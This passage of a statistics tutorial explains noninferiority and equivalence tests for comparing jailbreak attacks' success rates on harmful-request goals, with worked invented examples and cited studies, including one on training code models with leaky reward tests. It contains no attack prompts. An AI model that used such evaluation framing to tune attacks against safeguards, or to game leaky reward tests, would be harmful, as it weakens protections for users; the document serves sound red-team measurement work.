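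Only the lower limit of the confidence interval matters, so the test is one-sided. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit gives a test at the 2.5% level. The lower limit of a 90% interval gives a test at the 5% level.

For the six fixed datasets, the 95% interval for B − A is −0.78 to −0.22. The lower limit is above the noninferiority margin of −1, so B passes. The upper limit is below zero, so B is also demonstrably weaker than A. Both can be true because the test allows B to be weaker by less than the margin.

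Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, extend the test to clustered data and to scores more complicated than a success rate. They use a clustered standard error for the paired difference. Their example is a program that recognizes a person's activity from phone sensors. They tested whether a version with 10 decision trees was at most 0.036 worse than one with 100, on a score from 0 to 1. Across 25 people, the difference was −0.072 and the one-sided 95% lower bound was −0.093. The smaller version failed because this bound was below −0.036.

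The whole two-sided 95% interval, −0.097 to −0.047, lies below the margin of −0.036, so the data show that the new attack is worse by more than the margin. This is a stronger conclusion than a failure to prove noninferiority, which can simply mean that the study was too small.

### Fixing the population and the error level

Whether B passes depends on two choices that have nothing to do with its strength:

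| Conclusion applies to | Lower limit at one-sided 2.5% | Lower limit at one-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The six datasets tested | −0.78 (passes) | −0.74 (passes) |
| New datasets, $t$ interval | −1.03 (fails) | −0.92 (passes) |

For new datasets, the one-sided p-value is 0.03, between the two error levels. A sign-flip test gives a similar p-value, 0.031. Adding the 1-point margin to the six differences gives 0.6, −0.1, 1.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and only 2 of the 64 combinations of signs have an average at least as high as the observed one.

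B would pass even at the 2.5% level with the percentile bootstrap, which gives a lower limit of −0.85. But with six clusters the bootstrap's intervals are too narrow, which makes it easier for a new attack to pass a noninferiority test. The test by Hong and colleagues has the same problem because it uses the normal multiplier. They simulated it with 50 or more clusters in their main experiments and advise more caution when there are fewer.

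The team has to write down the population and the error level before the runs, as with the type of interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, likewise recommends choosing the unit of analysis before finalizing the design, and the main measure before running the experiment. Drug regulators usually require an error level of 2.5% for noninferiority trials. Hong and colleagues and Singh use 5%, which makes the test easier to pass.

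Even a written plan can leave room for choice in the margin. Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. The plan set a margin of 2 points unless a claim stated its own. None of the 16 claims did, but Singh at first used the largest loss each source reported as the margin. With those margins, four claims rested on too few test questions. Singh later withdrew this reading of the plan, and at the uniform 2-point margin only one of the 11 claims that could be assessed had too few.

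### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test checks whether the true difference $\delta$ lies within the margin $\Delta$ in both directions. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration analyzed in 1987 for comparisons of drug formulations. One test must reject $\delta\le-\Delta$ and the other must reject $\delta\ge\Delta$. Each can use the full error level, since the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once. At the 5% level, the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

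Schuirmann compared this procedure with an older rule, under which two drugs were accepted as equivalent if a test with enough planned power found no significant difference. The older rule perversely favors imprecise studies, because the same small observed difference is more likely to be significant in a more precise study, and so to prevent a finding of equivalence.

For the fixed datasets, the 90% interval for B − A is −0.74 to −0.26, so the two attacks are equivalent within 1 point. But a team that wants to replace A with B needs only the noninferiority test, because it would welcome a much stronger B. An equivalence test is appropriate when a difference in either direction would be a problem, for instance when researchers rewrite an attack's code and want to confirm that it still gives the same results.

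Singh applied the procedure to 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, with a margin of 2 points. Among 1,398 comparisons from an older public archive, 4.9% showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and about 69% showed neither. Among 309 comparisons from a more recent source, 17.2% showed equivalence, 6.1% showed a significant difference, and about 78% showed neither. Most of these evaluations were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

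In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested equivalence with only three runs per condition. They asked whether prompts that encourage longer reasoning help language models solve permutation puzzles. Across 12 models, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points. None of these gains was significant, and the paper reports results consistent with equivalence within 5 points.

Three runs are barely enough for that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the harder puzzles was 39.7% without the encouragement and 40.4% with it, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs. If the six runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and with four degrees of freedom the 90% interval is −2.9 to +4.3, inside the margin. Pairing the runs by seed leaves two degrees of freedom and raises the multiplier from 2.13 to 2.92. Unless pairing also reduced the standard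 error, the upper limit would be 5.6, outside the margin. Guo and colleagues give no bootstrap interval, because with three runs its lower end would always equal the lowest run's value.

The gains are also unlikely to be pure chance, since all 12 models moved in the same direction. If the prompts had no effect and the models' results were independent, this would happen in about one study in 2,000. The prompts probably help, but by much less than 5 points.

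### When a lower success rate is better

The signs reverse when researchers compare two defenses by an attack's success rate. Let $\delta$ be the success rate against the new defense minus the rate against the old one. A positive $\delta$ now means that the new defense is weaker, so the null hypothesis is $\delta\ge+\Delta$, and the upper confidence limit must be below $+\Delta$ to reject it.

Suppose the invented numbers came from a single attack that succeeded 39.5% of the time against an old defense and 40.0% against a new one. For new datasets, the 95% interval for the difference would be −0.03 to +1.03 percentage points. The upper limit is above +1, so the new defense fails the noninferiority test at the 2.5% level. An analyst who checked the lower limit out of habit would wrongly pass the defense, because −0.03 is well above −1.

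In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used an upper limit in a different setting. Zhang trained a small language model to write programs by rewarding programs that passed a set of tests. One version used the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang defined the gap as the second version's pass rate minus the first's on 292 held-out tasks, so a positive gap means the version trained with the original tests did worse.

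Zhang fixed a margin of 1.5 points before collecting any pilot data. With five training seeds per version, the gap was 0.20 points and the one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75. Zhang calculated the bound in six ways, with four kinds of bootstrap, a $t$ interval and sign flips, and the results ranged from 0.70 to 1.07. All six were below the margin, so noninferiority held whichever method was used, but they aren't independent confirmations because they use the same five seeds.

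The choice of error level could have made a difference. With only five seeds, a one-sided sign-flip test can pass at the 5% level but never at 2.5%. The $t$ interval has no such limit. If the largest of the six bounds had come from a $t$ interval, it would be about 1.33 at the 2.5% level, still below the margin.

### How many goals a test needs

The sample size follows from the rule for passing. B passes if $\hat d$ is at least $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors above −Δ. For this to happen with probability $1-\beta$ (the power), the true difference has to be another $z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors higher. With a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, this gives

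$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{(\delta+\Delta)^2}.$$

The denominator is the squared distance from the true difference to the margin. For the six fixed datasets, $\sigma$ is 5 points. With $\alpha=2.5\%$ and 80% power, the numerator is $(1.96+0.84)^2\times 25=196$, and a margin of 1 point requires:

| True value of B − A (points) | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 196 |
| −0.5 | 784 |
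| −0.75 | 3,136 |
| −0.9 | 19,600 |

Planning the test as if the attacks were equally strong is therefore optimistic if the team suspects that B is slightly weaker. With the example's 1,200 goals, B would pass about 93% of the time if its true deficit were 0.5 points, but only 28% of the time if it were 0.8.

These figures assume five runs per goal. With one run per goal, $\sigma$ is about 11.5 points, and showing noninferiority takes about 1,040 goals if the attacks are equally effective. The total number of runs is nearly the same as with five runs per goal, because almost all the noise in the example comes from variation between runs on the same goal.

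The number of datasets matters most for conclusions about new datasets. The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.506 points. If the true average deficit is 0.5 points, a study with six such datasets passes the noninferiority test at the 2.5% level about half the time, and 80% power requires about 11 datasets.

Hong and colleagues checked the formula by simulation, with clusters of 100 observations, a margin of 0.01 and a 5% error level. The formula gave 72 clusters for 80% power, and the new system passed in 80.2% of 1,000 simulated studies. With 58 clusters it passed in 74.0%. For these simulations, they had estimated the variance from a pilot sample of 2,000 clusters, and a much smaller pilot can make the formula's result unreliable. In the phone-sensor example, their pilot had three people and gave a difference of −0.015, about a fifth of the −0.072 they later found.

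An equivalence test needs more data than a noninferiority test with the same margin, because it can fail on either side. Singh's planning table lists 2,164 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to show equivalence within 2 points at typical rates of disagreement. The intended power is 80% at a true difference of zero, but the calculation uses $z_{1-\beta}=0.84$, which allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so the actual power is about 60%. Allowing 10% on each side raises $z_{1-\beta}$ to 1.28 and the number of questions needed to about 3,000. Singh's figure of 2,164 is correct for a one-sided noninferiority test at the 5% level.

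### Several datasets and several budgets

Most studies produce one result for each combination of dataset and budget. The team has to decide whether B must pass for every combination or only on average.

If B must pass in every cell, each test can use the full error level $\alpha$ without correction. If B is too weak in at least one cell, it can pass overall only if it passes there too, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds however strongly the cells are correlated, even when budgets share the same goals and responses. Separate confidence limits at each budget are therefore enough for this claim, and the team doesn't need a simultaneous band.

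Requiring B to pass on every dataset reduces power. Each dataset in the example has 200 goals, so its standard error is about 0.35 points and its lower limit at 2.5% is 0.69 points below the estimate. Only datasets 3 and 5 pass, with lower limits of −0.39 and −0.89. Even if B were exactly as strong as A on every dataset, it would have an 81% chance of passing on any one dataset but a 28% chance of passing on all six. Raising the chance of passing on all six to 80% would take about 350 goals per dataset, or 2,100 in total, compared with 196 in total for a test of the average.

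A test of the average needs no correction either, because it is a single test, but the team must fix the cell weights in advance. Its weakness is that a strong cell can compensate for a weak one. For example, B passes on average over the six datasets even though its estimated deficit on dataset 2 is 1.1 points, more than the margin.

Zhang's data may contain a case of this. The gap of 0.20 points is an average over all held-out tasks. On the 47 tasks where the original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the gap was 1.60 points (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), while on 81 tasks without known leaks it was 0.03. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data. Five tasks account for 60% of the summed gap on the leaky tasks, and the pattern did not replicate cleanly in two other models. The result is a reason to test leaky tasks separately next time, but it does not prove that leaky tests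 do harm there.

The tests need a correction if researchers run all of them and then claim noninferiority wherever B passes. If B were exactly 1 point worse on all six datasets, it would still pass on at least one of them 14% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 2.5% to 0.42%, and then only dataset 3 passes. Choosing a budget after seeing the curve also requires a correction, unless the simultaneous band already allows for the search over budgets.

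A team that cares more about some budgets than others can test them in a fixed order, each at the full error level, and stop at the first failure. It can then claim noninferiority at every budget before the failure. The team has to set the order in the plan, because a failure at the first budget ends the procedure even if B would have passed at every other budget.

### Could the test have detected a weak attack?

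Two attacks can have similar success rates because they are equally strong, or because the test could not distinguish a strong attack from a weak one. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to distinguish effective treatments from less effective ones assay sensitivity. For example, a trial in which a new painkiller matches an old one proves little if neither would have beaten a placebo in those patients.

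The same thing happens with attacks when nearly all goals are too hard or too easy. Adding 1,000 goals that neither attack can break, spread evenly over the six datasets, would move the lower limit for new datasets from −1.03 to −0.56. B would then pass at 2.5% even though it is no stronger. Technical failures can have a similar effect. If a fifth of all runs time out and count as failures for both attacks, the expected difference shrinks by a fifth.

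Such problems make it harder to show a difference in an ordinary test but easier to show noninferiority. Readers cannot detect them from the confidence interval.

The best safeguard is a third condition that should do worse, such as a deliberately weak attack or the plain harmful requests with no attack, tested on the same goals with the same budget and judge. The established attack should beat this condition by clearly more than the margin. Otherwise the weak condition could itself pass as noninferior, which is a realistic danger at large budgets. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests 50 times, the success rate came within 5 points of the best attack in the study by Chu and colleagues, which used a different judge. If that rough comparison were accurate, then with a margin of 6 points, "no attack" would count as no worse than the best attack.

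Zhang's study makes this kind of comparison with the untrained model. Both trained versions improved on it, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of held-out tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other, so the effect of training was measurable on these tasks. But the margin of 1.5 points is nearly as large as the smaller gains, so showing only that the loss was below the margin would not have ruled out that leaky tests wipe out most of the benefit of training. The upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss is more informative because it is less than half of even the smallest gain.

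In the study by Guo and colleagues, access to an exact solver raised accuracy on the puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%, so the test could detect an improvement. But this doesn't establish that the prompts made the models reason for longer, and without that, equal accuracy would not be evidence about the value of longer reasoning. Similarly, before concluding that attack B is as good as attack A, the team should confirm from the logs that both attacks ran as intended and used the budget they were given.

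## Rival ways to set the margin

The margin for attack B has so far been assumed to be 1 percentage point. For new datasets, B's lower limit is −1.03 points at the 2.5% level, so B fails with a margin of 1.0 and would pass with 1.1. Researchers choose margins in at least four ways, which give values from 0.6 to 2.4 points for B. Others set no margin and report only how large the loss could be.

### A fraction of the reference's proven effect

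Drug regulators start from what the established drug achieves. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US regulator's guidance for drug companies, mainly covers trials where a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment exists. Such a trial compares the new drug with the established one and has to show indirectly that the new drug beats a placebo that no patient received. With $C$, $T$ and $P$ for the effects of the established drug, the new drug and the placebo,

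$$T-P=(C-P)-(C-T).$$

If earlier trials show that $C-P$ is at least $M_1$, and the new trial shows that $C-T$ is below $M_1$, then the new drug must be better than a placebo. $M_1$, the whole effect of the established drug, is therefore the largest margin that makes sense. The FDA usually expects a smaller margin, $M_2$, which preserves as much of that effect as clinicians judge important.

The counterpart of a placebo is a plain harmful request with no attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plain requests succeed 10% of the time, and that earlier studies put A's advantage over them at 30 points, with a lower limit of 24. A cautious analyst uses the lower limit as $M_1$. To keep a fraction $f=90\%$ of the advantage, the margin is

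$$M_2=(1-f)\,M_1=0.1\times 24=2.4\ \text{points},$$

and B passes easily. $M_1$ on its own would be far too generous here, because an attack with a 17% success rate could count as no worse than A with 40%.

This rule has the advantage of tying the margin to how much there is to lose. It also prevents an attack that is no better than plain requests from passing, as long as A still works as well as it did in the earlier studies. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, calls this condition the constancy assumption. The draft requires a stricter margin if trial planners expect the assumption to fail to some degree.

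Constancy is doubtful for attacks because developers can train new models to resist published attacks. If A's advantage fell to 2 points on a new model, it would be smaller than the 2.4-point margin.

Attack researchers can avoid the assumption. International guideline E10, as FDA quotes it, generally rules out a placebo where an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, but no such objection applies to sending a model plain requests. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with all three groups the best design scientifically. With A, B and plain requests $P$ on the same goals, the analyst can compute

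$$e_i=B_i-0.9A_i-0.1P_i$$

for each goal. The mean of $e_i$ is above zero exactly when B keeps more than 90% of A's advantage. In the example it is $39.5-36-1=2.5$ points. If the six datasets gave an advantage of 30 points with a margin of error of 6, the lower limit for this mean would be at least 1.4, so B would pass without any help from earlier studies.

The main objection is that the fraction is arbitrary. B passes if the team wants to keep 95% of A's advantage (a margin of 1.2 points) and fails if it wants to keep 96% (0.96 points). EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to FDA's 2010 draft because it considered the choice of fraction subjective and often poorly understood. It proposed that meeting $M_1$ should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA didn't redefine $M_2$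 in the final version. EFSPI's proposal suits a regulator that wants to know whether a drug works at all, but a team that already has a working attack needs to know how much of that attack's strength it would give up.

### The loss that would change a decision

The team could instead work out how large B's deficit would have to be before switching became a mistake. Suppose it uses attacks to estimate how often a strong attacker succeeds against a system, and that an evaluation with B costs half as much per goal. The same money then pays for 2,400 goals instead of 1,200. With A, the success rate has a standard error of 1.41 points. With B, the standard error falls to 1.00, but every estimate is too low by B's deficit $L$. The typical total error is the same for both attacks when

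$$1.00^2+L^2=1.41^2,$$

which gives $L=1.0$ point. If B's deficit is smaller than that, switching to B gives more accurate estimates for the same money.

This calculation treats goals as independent draws and counts overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A team mainly worried about overstating a system's safety would choose a smaller margin. A team with a larger budget would too, because more goals reduce the standard error but not the deficit. With ten times as many goals for each attack, the break-even loss is 0.32 points.

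No other rule connects the margin to the reason for running the test. But readers of a published comparison use attacks for different purposes, so a margin that suits one team may be too wide for another. A researcher who wants B to pass can also look for a use that justifies a margin of 1.1 points.

### The noise between identical runs

In *ETA*, Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured their margin. Their method saves time by cutting a language model's reasoning short once a software tool returns its result. To check that this did no harm, they counted how many of 692 correct actions the model took across 155 customer-service tasks.

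Mitra and colleagues also ran four versions of the system that should all make the same decisions. These scored 337, 359, 351 and 334, and the differences came only from small variations in how the computer processed the requests. The team compared four pairs of these versions and used the largest difference, 3.18 points, as their margin. The new method was 2.02 points better than the strongest existing method, with a lower limit of −2.22, so it passed. It was 0.87 points better than another existing method, with a lower limit of −3.11, and passed narrowly.

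A measured margin leaves less room for wishful thinking than one based on a judgment about importance. It also seems reasonable to accept a loss no larger than the change from rerunning the same system.

Setting the margin from the noise between identical runs ties it to the differences an experiment of that size can detect, not the ones that matter. A smaller experiment has more noise and so gets a wider margin. Noise also averages out over many evaluations, while a real loss of 3 points lowers the expected result of every one.

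The measured margin is uncertain. Mitra and colleagues left out two of the six possible pairs. In one of those pairs, the versions scored 359 and 334, a difference of 3.61 points. The largest difference also tends to grow with the number of versions, and would be about 50% larger on average with ten than with four.

In the invented example, suppose the largest difference between any two of B's five runs on the 1,200 goals is seven successes. The noise margin is then 0.6 points. B fails for new datasets and even for the six tested ones, where its lower limit is −0.78. A's five runs agree on every goal, so if the team measured the noise with A instead, the margin would be zero and an attack could pass only by beating A.

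Noise is better used for planning the size of a study, once the team has decided what loss it can accept.

### A convention or a clinical figure

In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate for different speakers and topics. They used 10,240 recordings and required the 99% interval for each difference in accuracy to lie within 2 points of zero. Three of the four authors work for Resemble AI, which makes the detector.

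To justify their margin, they compared it with the wider margins of three clinical trials: 3.5 points in a trial of a treatment for blood clots, 8 in a trial of shorter or weaker antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, and 12 in an HIV trial.

A margin taken from earlier studies is hard to tailor to one's own results, and a common convention makes studies easier to compare. Singh's uniform 2-point margin, for instance, allowed claims about compressed models from many sources to be judged by the same standard. But a clinical margin reflects a particular trade-off. In the antibiotic trial, the trade-off was between a higher risk of needing further treatment and the benefit of giving children less medicine, which has no bearing on how many mistakes a speech detector may make.

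The detector was right 98.3% of the time. A 2-point drop in accuracy would more than double its error rate, from 1.7% to 3.7%. Its accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west, a difference of 1.0 point (99% interval 0.3 to 1.7). Müller and colleagues count the two groups as equivalent, although the error rate was about three quarters higher for western speakers. The formula for the interval treats recordings as independent, although they share speakers and sentences, so the interval may be too narrow.

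They argue that a 2-point margin is demanding because comparing random halves of a 2,560-recording subset can give an interval that crosses it. In one such split, of genuine recordings with harmless content, the interval ran from −2.7 to +0.8 points. This shows only that 1,280 recordings per group are too few to establish equivalence within 2 points.

### Absolute and relative margins near 0% and 100%

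An absolute margin of 1 point allows an attack that succeeds 2% of the time to lose half its successes, but one that succeeds 40% of the time to lose only 2.5% of them. A relative margin limits the share of successes that the new attack may lose. An analyst can also set a limit on the odds, $p/(1-p)$, the ratio of successes to failures. The table compares three rules that all allow a loss of about 1 point when A's success rate is 40%.

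| A's success rate | Largest loss with an absolute margin | Largest loss if B must keep 97.5% of A's successes | Largest loss if B's odds must be at least 0.96 times A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 points | 0.05 points | 0.08 points |
| 40% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 98% | 1.0 points | 2.45 points | 0.08 points |

The odds rule is strict near both 0% and 100%. The relative margin is strict near 0% but loose near 100%, where it would allow the failure rate to rise from 2% to 4.45%.

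Stricter margins require more goals. Reducing the margin from 1 percentage point to 0.05 multiplies the number of goals needed by 400 if the paired differences vary as much as before, but they usually vary less when success rates are near 0%. If their variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, it is about 12 times smaller at 2% than at 40%, so a test with a 0.05-point margin at 2% would need about 33 times as many goals as one with a 1-point margin at 40%.

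The right scale depends on how the result will be used. A relative margin suits a team that needs a steady supply of successful attacks to train a defense, because it limits the share of successes lost. An absolute margin is appropriate if the team reports a system's success rate to the nearest percentage point. To test a relative margin, the analyst can compute $B_i-0.975A_i$ for each goal and check that the lower confidence limit for the mean is above zero.

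### Three grounds for one margin

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, combined several of these approaches. Using survey answers from 442,067 people, they tested whether an inherently interpretable model was as good as nine alternatives at predicting who had ever had a heart attack. They gave three reasons for setting the margin at 0.005 AUROC: they considered smaller differences unimportant in practice, the margin was about a tenth of the 0.05 drop they saw after removing two questions that gave away the diagnosis, and it was similar to the standard deviation between seeds.

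All three arguments for the 0.005 margin have weaknesses. The paper gives no calculation to support its claim about practical importance. The 0.05 drop measures the effect of two survey questions, not the readable model's advantage over guessing. That advantage is 0.343, since the model's AUROC without those questions is 0.843 and guessing gives 0.5. A better argument for the margin is that it preserves 98.5% of this advantage. The third argument relies on the standard deviation between seeds, which overstates the noise in the differences between models. Each seed also produced a new split of the data, which affects all models alike and largely cancels in a paired comparison.

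The readable model was noninferior to all nine alternatives. But with the two questions removed, the AUROCs of all ten models were within 0.0045 of each other, so the margin was wider than the gap between the best and the worst. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly matters for this task. That is plausible, but a test with this margin could have distinguished the models only if the true gaps were larger than those they observed.

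### No margin, only a bound

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, leaves the margin out. The study tested whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computations. Across 11,216 paired trials, their answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is pure guessing. Ferrara reverses the equivalence test and reports the smallest margin at which it would succeed,

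$$\delta^*=\hat\theta-0.5+z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed AUROC. The result is 0.15 percentage points. An analyst can't tailor this number to a desired verdict, and readers can compare it with whatever margin suits them.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report similar bounds. They studied how scores change when the language model acting as judge is replaced by a newer version. One experiment tested whether giving both versions the same facts brings their scores closer together. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. In another experiment, with only 33 research proposals, the bound was 0.427, and they call that result inconclusive.

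A bound computed from the data doesn't by itself establish equivalence. An equivalence test is informative because it can fail, but when the margin is set from the data to be just wide enough, every study passes, however small. For the six fixed datasets, the data rule out a loss of more than 0.78 points. With only 20 goals and the same average and spread, the bound would be 2.8 points, and B would be "equivalent within 2.8 points". The bound is a valid confidence limit, but calling B "no worse" also requires a judgment that a loss of that size is acceptable. Ferrara goes slightly too far in describing the models' answers as equivalent to guessing, though few readers would object when the bound is 0.15 points.

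The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the decision open. A team choosing between A and B will apply some margin anyway, and if it sets the margin after seeing the bound, it may choose one that fits the bound.

### What the rules imply for attack B

| Rule | Margin (points) | New datasets (lower limit −1.03) | The six datasets tested (lower limit −0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% of A's proven advantage | 2.4 | Passes | Passes |
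| Convention of 2 points | 2.0 | Passes | Passes |
| Loss at which B stops being worth its lower cost | 1.0 | Fails | Passes |
| Largest difference between B's own runs | 0.6 | Fails | Fails |
| No margin | None | Loss below 1.03 | Loss below 0.78 |

The third rule is the best basis for replacing A, because it compares what the team would lose with what it would gain. The retained fraction is useful as an upper limit on the margin, since a decision-based margin that allowed the loss of most of A's advantage over plain requests would be suspect. Whichever rule the team uses, it should publish the lower limit so that readers with other needs can apply their own margin.

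### Margins that change with the budget

A's advantage over plain requests depends on the number of attempts, because plain requests also succeed more often when someone repeats them. With $S_A(b)$ and $S_0(b)$ for the success rates of A and of plain requests at budget $b$, the retained-fraction rule gives

$$\Delta(b)=(1-f)\,\big[S_A(b)-S_0(b)\big].$$

A cautious analyst would again use the lower limit of the difference in brackets. If A leads by 30 points at one attempt, keeping 90% of that lead allows a loss of up to 3 points. In Chouldechova and colleagues' rough comparison, plain requests came within 5 points of the best attack at about 50 attempts. The same rule would then allow a loss of only half a point, while a fixed margin of 2.4 points would let a new attack lose almost half of the advantage. At budgets where A has no proven advantage, the rule gives no margin, so the team can't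 run a meaningful noninferiority test.

A decision-based margin should change with the budget only if the consequences of a loss do. In either case, the plan should give the formula for the margin, not just its value at one budget, so that the team can't choose a convenient margin for each part of the curve after seeing it.

### Fixing the margin before the results

Preregistration means recording the plan before seeing the results, ideally where others can check the date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues fixed their margin in version-controlled files before the main runs but didn't use a public registry. Zhang and Yang stored digital fingerprints of their settings, prompts and analysis code before each of six stages, and logged 17 later amendments. One of their early comparisons looked significant with only nine observations but not in the full planned sample. Because their plan didn't include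 a smallest effect of interest, they could report only bounds.

Mitra and colleagues set their margin before looking at the effect of their new method, but they used some of the same runs to set the margin and measure the effect. The version that scored 337 helped set the margin because the difference between it and the version that scored 359 was the largest of the pairs they compared. They also compared the new method with the 337 version. An unluckily low score in that run would both widen the margin and make the new method look better. Using separate runs to set the margin would avoid this.

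The plan should also cover the possibility that A performs differently than expected. The European Medicines Agency says a margin may no longer be appropriate when this happens with a reference treatment. In the example, the team could require A to beat plain requests by at least 24 points in the new study, and draw no conclusion about noninferiority if it doesn't.

### Losses that add up over successive attacks

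Once B replaces A, the next candidate may be compared with B instead of A. Suppose five successive attacks are each 1 point worse than the last. With a margin of 2.4 points and the example's standard error of 0.207, each would almost certainly pass a noninferiority test against its predecessor. The fifth would succeed 35% of the time instead of A's 40%, a loss of more than twice the margin. Medical statisticians call this biocreep.

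Recomputing the margin from each new reference attack doesn't prevent small losses from accumulating. If each attack keeps exactly 90% of its predecessor's advantage over plain requests, the fifth successor to attack A keeps $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of A's advantage. Reporting bounds instead of margins doesn't prevent this either. Zhang and Yang note that their bounds don't limit the slow build-up of small effects over many generations of a system.

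The simplest protection is to keep A as the permanent reference and test every candidate against it on the same goals. In the example, the first replacement would pass, the second would usually fail and the third would almost certainly fail. If A no longer works on current systems, the team can divide the total loss it is willing to accept among the planned replacements. A total of 2.4 points over five replacements gives each a margin of 0.48 points. With six datasets and the same spread, even an attack exactly as strong as its predecessor would fail that test about half the time.

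## When a small but resolved difference matters

On the six datasets tested, attack B is clearly weaker than attack A, but by clearly less than 1 percentage point. Researchers disagree about how much attention such a difference deserves. Some would report it because small effects can add up over many attempts, while others would count it only if it exceeds a threshold the team set in advance.

### Enough trials resolve almost any difference

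The standard error of a paired difference shrinks as the number of goals grows, so any nonzero true difference eventually becomes significant. With the example's standard deviation of 5 points, a study needs 784 goals for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.5 points, 78,400 for 0.05 points and 7.84 million for 0.005 points. Two attacks that differ in even one setting are unlikely to have exactly the same true success rate. A low p-value in a very large study therefore reflects the size of the study more than the difference between the attacks.

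Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) describe this problem in *Too Big to Fail*, a survey of information systems research, where online data often provide well over 10,000 observations. Many of the papers they surveyed supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

Attack researchers can easily get large samples by sending the same prompts repeatedly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes its differences as modest in absolute terms but statistically stable, given the many samples per configuration. This stability applies to reruns of the same prompts and doesn't extend to new ones. Extra goals also can't resolve every difference for new datasets, because with only six datasets the standard error can't fall below about 0.15 points. A deficit below about 0.4 points would therefore usually stay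 unresolved.

### The dispute over small effects

The dispute comes from psychology, where researchers often express an effect as a correlation $r$ between 0 and 1. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call an effect of $r=0.05$ very small for a single event but say it could matter before long. They recommend judging an effect against familiar benchmarks or by its concrete consequences. For example, the effect of antihistamines on sneezing and a runny nose has an $r$ of about 0.11, and many people still find them worth taking.

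Götz and colleagues (2022) defend small effects more broadly, by analogy with genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait. An attack could improve through ten changes that each add half a point, and a field that ignored half-point gains would miss them all. Publishing only large effects also distorts the record, because large estimates are more likely to be exaggerated. Funder and Ozer suspect that most correlations of 0.40 or more in psychology are gross overestimates.

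The psychologist Daniël Lakens, by contrast, asks researchers to state, before they collect data, the smallest effect that would interest them, because otherwise no result could count against the claim that an effect matters. Primbs et al. (2022) reject the analogy with genetics and warn that Götz and colleagues' argument could become a "blanket justification" for any small effect. They also point out that researchers need to evaluate effects in relative terms.

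Defenders of small effects can reply that thresholds are often arbitrary. Funder and Ozer criticize the psychologist Jacob Cohen's popular labels on this ground, because they call correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 small, medium and large regardless of purpose. But a team can also derive its threshold from consequences, as with the margin based on B's lower cost. Both sides then judge an effect by its consequences, and they disagree mainly about who has to show that a small effect has any.

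In attack research, that burden should fall on the author who claims that a small difference matters. The author can calculate how the difference accumulates over attempts or, better, measure it. An author who makes no such claim should still publish the difference and its interval so that others can combine them with later results.

### How differences accumulate over attempts

Suppose one attack succeeds on 0.10% of attempts and another on 0.12% (invented numbers). If attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success on every goal, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

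| Attempts per goal | Weaker attack (0.10%) | Stronger attack (0.12%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 69.9% | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

At 1,000 attempts, the gap is more than 300 times as large as at one attempt, which supports Funder and Ozer's side. But the gap peaks at about 910 attempts and then shrinks, because both attacks have succeeded on nearly every goal. When successes are common, the gap peaks almost immediately. If the two attacks had a 40.0% and a 39.5% chance of success per attempt on every goal, the gap would grow from 0.5 percentage points at one attempt to 0.6 at two, then fall to 0.3 at five.

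A study would need about 430,000 attempts per attack to detect a difference as small as 0.02 points 80% of the time, even if the attempts were independent.

The calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard. If they aren't, the same average rates can lead to very different gaps:

| How the successes are spread over goals | Weaker attack after 1,000 attempts | Stronger attack after 1,000 attempts | Gap (points) |
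|---|---|---|---|
| All goals have the same chance | 63.2% | 69.9% | 6.7 |
| Chances vary smoothly, with most near zero | 30.2% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
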